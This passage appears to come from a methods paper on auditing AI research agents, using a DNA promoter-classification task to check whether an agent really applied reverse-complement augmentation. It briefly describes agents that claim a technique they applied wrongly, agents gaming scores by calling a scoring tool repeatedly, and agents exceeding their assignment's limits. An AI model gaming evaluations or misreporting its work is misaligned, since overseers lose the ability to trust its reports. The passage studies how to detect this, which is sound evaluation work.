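These auditors were looking for misconduct, however, and errors in programming a technique are usually unintentional. An agent that reversed its DNA sequences without swapping the letters would pass the audit. Its test score could still be genuine, and even good if other changes had improved the classifier.

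It can also be unclear which model a score belongs to. Codex's three-day forest-carbon run, for example, beat the published model on the validation data but not on the test data. The paper's text attributes this to an overfitted ensemble, but a results table labels the validation result as the ensemble's and the test result as a single model's. A reviewer has to establish which model produced each score before checking the final model for a technique.

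### Before the run

For the promoter task, two or more genomics specialists would each write a list of suitable techniques before seeing any trajectory. This would keep them from adding a technique just because an agent missed it. Comparing the lists would also show how much the specialists agree, which nobody tested for the criteria in KWBench.

Each entry should describe what counts as correct use, when leaving the technique out would be right, and what else would give the same benefit. For training on reverse-complement copies, one alternative is to average the predictions for a sequence and its reverse complement. A less obvious one is to use a model that already learned from reverse complements during pretraining, like the DNA models described in *Bio-xLSTM* (2024). An agent that picked one of these models would get some of the benefit without writing any augmentation code.

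Next, the model gets the open question from the four-condition design, in a fresh session without tools or web access. A follow-up question can then cover details, such as whether to make the copies before or after setting aside the validation data. It has to come second because it gives the technique away. If the agent later makes the copies too early, the answer to the follow-up helps to show whether it did not know the right order or knew it and failed to apply it.

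### A function with the right name

Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent finishes the promoter task and writes in its summary that it "added reverse-complement augmentation". Its validation score has risen from 0.70 to 0.74. A keyword search of its code finds this function:

```python
def reverse_complement(seq):
    return seq[::-1]
```

The function reverses the DNA string (`[::-1]` in Python) but doesn't replace each base with its complement, so GATTACA becomes ACATTAG instead of TGTAATC. It runs without an error and the training program calls it, so someone who only searched for its name would count this as a use of the technique.

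Reversing DNA without swapping the letters can be deliberate. *Generator-Aligned Representation Interfaces for Diagnostic Soft Equivariance* (2026) does it to test how models handle a change of order, and states that the operation is not a reverse complement. Here, though, the agent claimed to have made reverse complements.

The simplest test is to run the function on GATTACA and compare the result with the known answer. Ma's formal definition implies that applying the function twice restores the original sequence, but checking this would not catch the faulty function, because reversing a string twice also restores it. This check does catch other bugs, such as changing every A to T and then every T to A, which leaves no T at all. Ma's definition also leaves the letter N unchanged, so a few sequences containing N belong in the test.

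Keyword searches can also miss real uses. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, a search for commands that named AstroSage's folder detected its use in only 66.1% of runs on the astronomy questions. When the researchers also counted scripts that loaded AstroSage, they found that nearly all runs had used it. Similarly, a keyword search could miss a DNA function that an agent named `flip_strand` or took from a library.

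A tool that analyzes code can do some of the reading more reliably than a keyword search. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) look for unwanted changes by coding agents, using a tool that extracts the imports, variables and functions from a file and compares them with a reference version. The tool doesn't run the code, so it can't show that the agent's program ever used a function, and it could miss unconnected components like those AIDE wrote.

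The reviewer therefore has to follow the data from the training file to the classifier. If the agent used Ma's version of augmentation, about half of the training sequences should change on each pass, while their labels stay the same. Augmentation must have been on in the run that produced the final model, not just in an earlier experiment. To look for leaks, the reviewer can search the training data for the reverse complement of every validation sequence.

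Checking whether an agent applied a technique depends on what the agent saved. Zhong and colleagues told their agents to save training logs, a summary and the full session log after each round of experiments, which makes such a check possible. They also told the agents to delete intermediate models to free disk space, so checking an earlier version could mean training it again.

### Removing the technique

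To measure the function's effect on the score, the reviewer trains three versions of the classifier. One keeps the agent's function, one leaves it out, and one replaces it with a correct one. Everything else stays the same. Each version needs several runs with different random seeds, because scores vary by chance.

Suppose the average scores are 0.74 with the agent's function, 0.75 without it and 0.77 with the correct one. The rise from 0.70 must have come from something other than the function, perhaps a lower learning rate that the agent set at the same time. If the gain from 0.75 to 0.77 is larger than the usual variation between seeds, the technique would have helped had the agent applied it correctly. In the count of techniques used, this run is a failure of execution, even if the agent reports that it applied the technique.

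Removing the code for a technique can also reveal that it never ran. If two training runs with the same seed give exactly the same predictions with and without that code, the program probably never used it. A small difference is harder to interpret, because an extra random step can change the course of training even if it does nothing useful.

The agent would still have applied the technique if it had written a correct function and removing that function had not changed the score. Another change might already have provided the same benefit, or the technique might not help this classifier. So it's worth recording whether the agent used the technique separately from whether the technique helped.

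Ma offers another measure, which needs no labels:

symmetry flip rate = sequences whose predicted class changes for the reverse complement / all sequences tested

If the classifier changes its answer for 90 of 600 sequences, the flip rate is 15%. A lower rate in the version with correct copies would suggest that the classifier had learned something from them. But a low rate alone doesn't show that the agent applied the technique. Averaging the predictions for both readings always reduces the rate to zero, and a useless classifier that labels every sequence "promoter" also has a rate of zero.

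### Asking the agent to check its own work

Much of this checking would be unnecessary if agents did it themselves, but telling them to do so had little effect in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*. The researchers tested four prompts. The first didn't mention checking, and the second asked the agent to verify its answer. The third also asked it to report its expected score and its evidence, and the fourth told it not to submit until its own check was convincing.

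The share of runs in which the agent checked its work against some reference rose only from 19% for the weakest version to 22% for the strongest. In about three-quarters of runs, it checked only the format of its answer. An agent with the faulty DNA function could easily pass such a check, since its output file would have the right columns.

The researchers then gave two models, Qwen-122B and Step-3.7-Flash, a tool that scored their current answer whenever they asked. The share of runs with a reference-based check roughly tripled, whichever prompt the agent had. The researchers acknowledge that part of this increase is just use of the tool itself, but results also improved. On the three tasks where the specialist was better, Qwen-122B closed 92% of the gap to the specialist's score with the tool and 82% without it. Step-3.7-Flash closed 89% with the tool and 87% without it. The average cost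 of a run rose by 40 to 50%.

The tool had access to the true answers, which someone with a new scientific problem doesn't have, so it shows the most that such help might achieve. The agent could also use it to search for a good score by trial and error. The researchers flagged 4.4% of the runs for this, with the agent calling the tool up to 111 times. Excluding these runs barely changed the results.

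As a more realistic substitute, the researchers suggest a tool that scores the agent on a validation set. For promoters, this could be a set of labelled sequences that the agent can't open, with a limit on how often it can ask for a score. Weaker checks include comparing the classifier with a very simple one, measuring its flip rate, and running its functions on examples with known answers. These may catch an error in the code, but they don't show how good the predictions are.

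Some of these tools would spoil a test of whether an agent uses a technique unprompted. A tool that checks whether GATTACA becomes TGTAATC strongly hints at the technique, so in runs without a hint, only the reviewer should use it, after the agent has finished.

### Can a language model do the reviewing?

Reading hundreds of long trajectories is slow, so researchers often use another language model, called a judge, to label them. The 19% and 22% in the verification experiment come from such labels. A DeepSeek model wrote a free-form description of each trajectory, and the researchers grouped the descriptions automatically. They give no figures for how well these labels match human ones. Labelling errors probably can't explain a tripling, but they might explain a change of three percentage points.

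To validate a judge, people label a sample of the same trajectories without seeing the judge's answers. The people's labels should also be compared with each other, because a judge can't be expected to match people who disagree. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two to four people labelled each trajectory as a success or failure. Pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time on average, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

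Simple percentages can flatter a judge when one answer is much more common than the other. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and images, shows how much this matters. One of its judges rated the user's side of each interaction and agreed with a human on 77 of 100 cases. The human had passed 90 of the 100, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed more often. The kappa was only 0.142, which implies that about 73% agreement was to be expected by chance:

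kappa = (0.77 − 0.732) / (1 − 0.732) = 0.14

Techniques that agents rarely use create the same problem. If five of 100 agents use reverse-complement copies, a judge that always answers "not used" is right 95% of the time but misses all five. A study should report how many of the real uses the judge found and how many of the uses it reported were real.

Judges tend to do well on clear cases. In *ScopeBench* (2026), a judge decided whether agents had gone beyond the limits of their assignment, and five people labelled the same 100 trajectories. The people were unanimous on 68, and the judge agreed with them on 67 of those. It did much worse on the 26 trajectories that most of them considered acceptable, wrongly flagging nine, though at least one person had also seen a violation in eight of those nine. The judge's developers had these labels while building it, which may have helped it, so they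 also had people label a second sample.

Agreement also varies with the question the judge is asked. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of agents working together, the judge's kappa ranged from 0.508 to 0.725 across four aspects of the same kind of run. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), the judge used grading notes to assess one small goal at a time, and kappa was between 0.84 and 0.92. The second study's figures are probably a little high because the researchers counted ambiguous cases as agreement. Still, narrow questions with clear grading notes seem a sensible choice.

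For the promoter task, one could ask the judge whether the program that trained the final model called a function that both reverses the sequence and swaps the letters, and require it to quote the lines of code. This would be better than asking "Did the agent use its knowledge of DNA?" A person could then check every reported use and a random sample of the rest. The sample is necessary because judges err in both directions. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, the judge and human graders disagreed on 148 individual criteria, and the judge was too lenient on 79 and too strict on 69.

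### How many runs are enough?

Even a perfect review of one run shows only what the agent did that time. Let p be the true probability that an agent uses a technique in a run. If the runs are independent, the probability that it never uses the technique in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no use at all, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

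p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent doesn't use a technique in any of five runs, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its true rate of use is 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.451, or about 45%. For 30 runs with no use, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095, or about 9.5%. If the true rate were above the bound, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no use.

| Runs, none with the technique | Upper bound on the true rate |
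|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |

An agent that uses reverse-complement copies in four runs out of ten could quite easily go five runs without using them. The single runs behind most AGENT4SCI results are therefore almost no evidence that an agent would never use a particular technique on a task. AGENT4SCI's auditors caught all five known cases of gaming, but by the same formula, their miss rate on similar cases could still be as high as 45%. The three auditors judged the same five cases, so their judgments don't count as 15 independent tests.

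The bound also assumes that the review catches every use. If it caught only 80% of them, 30 runs with none detected would still allow a true rate as high as about 12% (9.5% divided by 0.8). If the 30 runs are spread over 30 different tasks, they limit only the average rate across tasks, so an agent could still use the technique regularly on one of them.

Thirty runs can be cheap or very expensive. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, the language model cost about $0.12 per run on the promoter task, or $3.50 for 30 runs, not counting the GPU that ran the agent's code. Zhong and colleagues allowed eight GPUs for 12 hours per run. With that budget, 30 runs of one task would take 2,880 GPU-hours, and adding 30 runs with a naming prompt for comparison would double that.
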